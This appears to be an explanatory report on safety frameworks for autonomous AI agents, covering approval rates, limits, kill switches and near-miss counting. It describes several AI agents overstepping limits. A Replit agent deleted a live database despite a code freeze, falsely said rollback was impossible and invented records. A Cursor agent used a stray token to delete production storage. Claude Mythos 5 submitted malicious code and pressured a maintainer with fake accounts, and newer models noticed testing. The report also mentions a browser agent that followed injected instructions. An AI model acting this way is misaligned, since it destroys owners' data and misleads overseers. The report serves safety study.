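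Requiring no critical incidents has the same flaw. Suppose the refund agent has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing one on each request. Over eight weeks and 56,000 requests, it has a 33% chance of a clean record. If the dispute agent has a 1 in 100 chance on each of its 40 cases, its chance of a clean record is 67%. The dispute agent is twice as likely to qualify, even though it is 500 times as likely to cause a critical incident on each run. Requiring a minimum number of runs as well as a minimum time would fix much of this.

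### What a high approval rate means

To become Senior, an agent needs staff to accept more than 95% of its recommendations. IMDA, by contrast, warns that a high acceptance rate may mean reviewers are approving an agent's actions without checking them, so it advises firms to track how often reviewers reject or change those actions. It also suggests timing the reviews, since very quick decisions can be a sign of fatigue.

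Suppose the refund agent is wrong on 10% of its recommendations, and tired staff notice only 40% of the errors. They reject 4% of recommendations and accept 96%, so the agent passes. More careful staff would catch 80% of the errors and accept 92%, and the same agent would fail. IMDA's position is stronger, given how rarely Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. Before using an approval rate to promote the agent, the shop should measure how many errors its reviewers miss, for example by planting some.

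The Cloud Security Alliance's security checks also leave a gap for this agent. They require adversarial testing only for promotion to Principal, but a Senior refund agent already talks to the public and pays out money, so customers have good reason to look for wording that tricks it. The framework does require penetration testing at Senior level, though this may not cover such tricks.

### Limits and stopping

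The frameworks are more useful on limits. IMDA tells firms to "prefer deterministic rather than non-deterministic limits", such as access controls rather than instructions to the model. If a firm has to rely on a weaker limit, it should add monitoring or human review. IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to capture in fixed rules, such as harmful content, where a model may be the better check.

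IMDA's framework says humans should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments, before an agent takes them. Read strictly, this would send all 400 of the shop's daily refunds to staff. But it also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, which is how the shop's £100 limit works.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can override it or halt it in a safe state. The Cloud Security Alliance wants a manual kill switch that works in under a second. A fast switch helps only after someone notices the problem. At the shop, detecting a rise in wrongful refunds takes hours, so cutting the shutdown time from a minute to a second would make almost no difference.

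IMDA also warns that people may become a less reliable fallback as agents take over entry-level work, because staff may forget how to do critical tasks by hand. If nobody at the shop had assessed a damaged kettle for a year, the staff queue would be a weaker fallback than the shop had planned for.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a platform where an agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. He posted publicly about the project as he worked.

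On the ninth day, the agent deleted the application's live database, even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told it to change nothing without permission. The database held records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had seen empty query results and "panicked". The model generated that explanation too, so it may not describe the real cause. IMDA gives a similar warning about agents' written reasoning.

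The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback could not recover the data. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. According to Lemkin's posts, the agent had also invented thousands of user records earlier in the project, despite repeated instructions in capital letters not to create fake data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company said it would automatically keep development and live databases separate, make it easier to restore a project, and add a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change code.

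A short trial could easily have missed this failure. An agent with a 5% chance each day of making such an error has a 66% chance of getting through eight days without one. Lemkin's first eight days were therefore weak evidence that the ninth would be safe.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, had a similar failure in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident publicly. A coding agent in the Cursor editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. It searched for another way to proceed and found an access token in an unrelated file. It used the token to tell Railway, the hosting company, to delete a storage volume.

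The volume held the live database. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so one command deleted both. Crane said this took nine seconds and required no confirmation. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway's system allowed its use for much more. The latest separate backup was three months old. Railway later recovered the data and changed the command so that deletions no longer take effect immediately.

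### Which requirements would have helped?

Neither founder was testing a framework, so the matches below are inferred from their accounts. Singapore, the Cloud Security Alliance and the US agencies published their documents after the Replit deletion.

| What went wrong | Control that was absent or failed | Requirement that would have applied |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent could change the live database during a test project | Limit: no separation between development and live data | Least privilege, in all three voluntary frameworks |
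| The code freeze was only an instruction | Gate: nothing outside the model enforced the freeze | IMDA: enforce limits in software |
| Lemkin had to rely on the agent for advice about recovery | Fallback: it worked, but the agent said it wouldn't | NIST, NSA and CISA: rehearse recovery |
| A token for web addresses could delete PocketOS's storage | Limit: the token allowed too much | Cloud Security Alliance: list the permitted actions |
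| The deletion took effect at once | Gate: no approval or delay | IMDA: human approval before irreversible actions |
| The backups disappeared with the data | Fallback: one command defeated both copies | NIST, NSA and CISA: keep clean copies for recovery |

Blocking the agents' access to live data would probably have prevented both deletions, because their mistakes would then have destroyed only test data. Security engineers were recommending such limits long before AI agents existed.

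Monitoring would have helped much less. In each case, a single action did the damage, and a person would have had seconds at most to react. An automatic halt after repeated failures wouldn't have worked, because the deletion commands succeeded.

The EU AI Act would probably have required nothing in either case, even if its high-risk duties had been in force. A general coding assistant isn't on its list of high-risk uses, although it can destroy a company's data.

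It is less certain that PocketOS would have complied with a voluntary framework if it had adopted one. A firm can believe that it follows least privilege while its tokens allow far more than their labels suggest. Two recommendations address this. IMDA tells firms to attempt forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work. NIST, NSA and CISA tell them to expect agents to "frequently" find and exploit misconfigurations. An engineer would have discovered the problem in a few minutes by trying to delete a disposable test volume with the web-address token, but would first have had to know that the token was in a file the agent could reach.

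For the refund agent, the equivalent check is to search everything the agent can read for passwords and tokens, then try each one against the payment service.

### An attack that recurred on replay

Each deletion was publicly observed only once, so it is hard to say how likely the agents were to do the same again. A July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute is more informative. During a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reports that no harm resulted.

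The institute then replayed the scenario (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). The model attacked again, and it attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This suggests that the failure was systematic rather than due to chance. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better results may not carry over to ordinary use.

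The most relevant advice is again to limit the agent. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend letting it connect only to listed addresses where possible, through a monitored gateway. A list that left out the software project's site would have blocked the submission regardless of the model's output. The agencies published this advice in October, three months after the incident.

### Evidence from working systems

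Failures show what can go wrong but not how often agents work safely. For that, most of the public evidence comes from the firms that run them. IMDA collected case studies from companies and government bodies, and observes that most agents in businesses combine fixed rules with some autonomy. The examples fit that description:

- Dayos, a software company, lets an agent resolve 60% of its internal IT tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.
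- The Bank of Singapore uses agents to draft reports on where clients' wealth came from. People check the figures and make every decision.
- Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent for its payroll. Before each monthly run, a manager sets the largest total that the agent may transfer, and separate hardware blocks anything above it.
- GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, first gave coding agents to its own staff, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It is now extending access to other agencies.

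Terminal 3's arrangement resembles the refund agent's gate, with a ceiling that nothing the agent writes can raise. Dayos divides tickets by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The shop could sort refund requests the same way.

These accounts show that firms can run agents within strict limits and still find them useful. Dayos, for example, reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees. The accounts are much weaker evidence that the limits make agents safe, because the companies are describing their own systems, and firms that have had a serious failure are less likely to volunteer for a government publication. Dayos audits a sample of the automatic tickets every two weeks, but the case study doesn't give the error rate.

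Google and Singaporean agencies jointly tested agents that operate a web browser, in one of the more candid cases. When applying for social assistance, the agent included irrelevant personal details in "a significant number of cases". In another test, it sometimes followed malicious instructions to visit arbitrary websites. The agencies published these failures because the trial was meant to find them, whereas a company describing a product it already uses has less reason to look for failures.

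The Cloud Security Alliance's own example has similar weaknesses. An unnamed healthcare IT team adopted the framework after a near miss with an over-privileged automation. Staff then approved more than 95% of the new agent's recommendations without changes. The account omits how many recommendations the agent made, how many errors staff missed, and any comparison with another team.

Critical infrastructure is no further ahead. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents proposed or built for power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks. It finds the same four gaps in each field: no safety guarantees when conditions change or someone attacks, no standard tests of trustworthiness, little use of formal verification and runtime monitoring together, and inadequate human oversight.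 It also finds that researchers often validate these systems on benchmarks that don't match the demands of real operation. The paper recommends graded certification like aviation's.

### Comparison groups and near misses

Suppose two shops each report a month without a wrongful payment above £100. The first shop's gate refused 300 proposals above that limit, and the second shop's gate refused none. Only the first shop has evidence that its gate prevented anything. The second shop's agent may never have proposed a payment above the limit, and the gate might not work if it ever does.

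A comparison group would help separate the effects of the agent from those of its limits. A shop shouldn't remove the gate for half of its customers to create one, but it could give the agent stand-in tools that don't move money, record what it would have done without the gate, and count how many proposed payments were wrong. To test something less dangerous, such as a new alert, the shop could randomly assign requests to the old and new versions.

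Counts of near misses are useful because serious incidents are rare. NIST, NSA and CISA define a near miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Suppose a firm averages one serious incident a year. Two in one year could easily be chance, since about 26% of years would have two or more. If the firm also averages 100 near misses a year, or about eight a month, a month with 17 would be strong evidence of a change, because fewer than 1% of normal months would have that many.

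Under the agencies' definition, a control incident must come from the agent's own uninstructed actions, so an attack by a customer who plants instructions in a message doesn't count. The refund shop should record both, in separate columns, so that it knows whether to examine the agent or the people writing to it.

Firms rarely publish such counts, which makes it hard for them to learn from one another's close calls. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. It lists sharing incident information as an area for future work.
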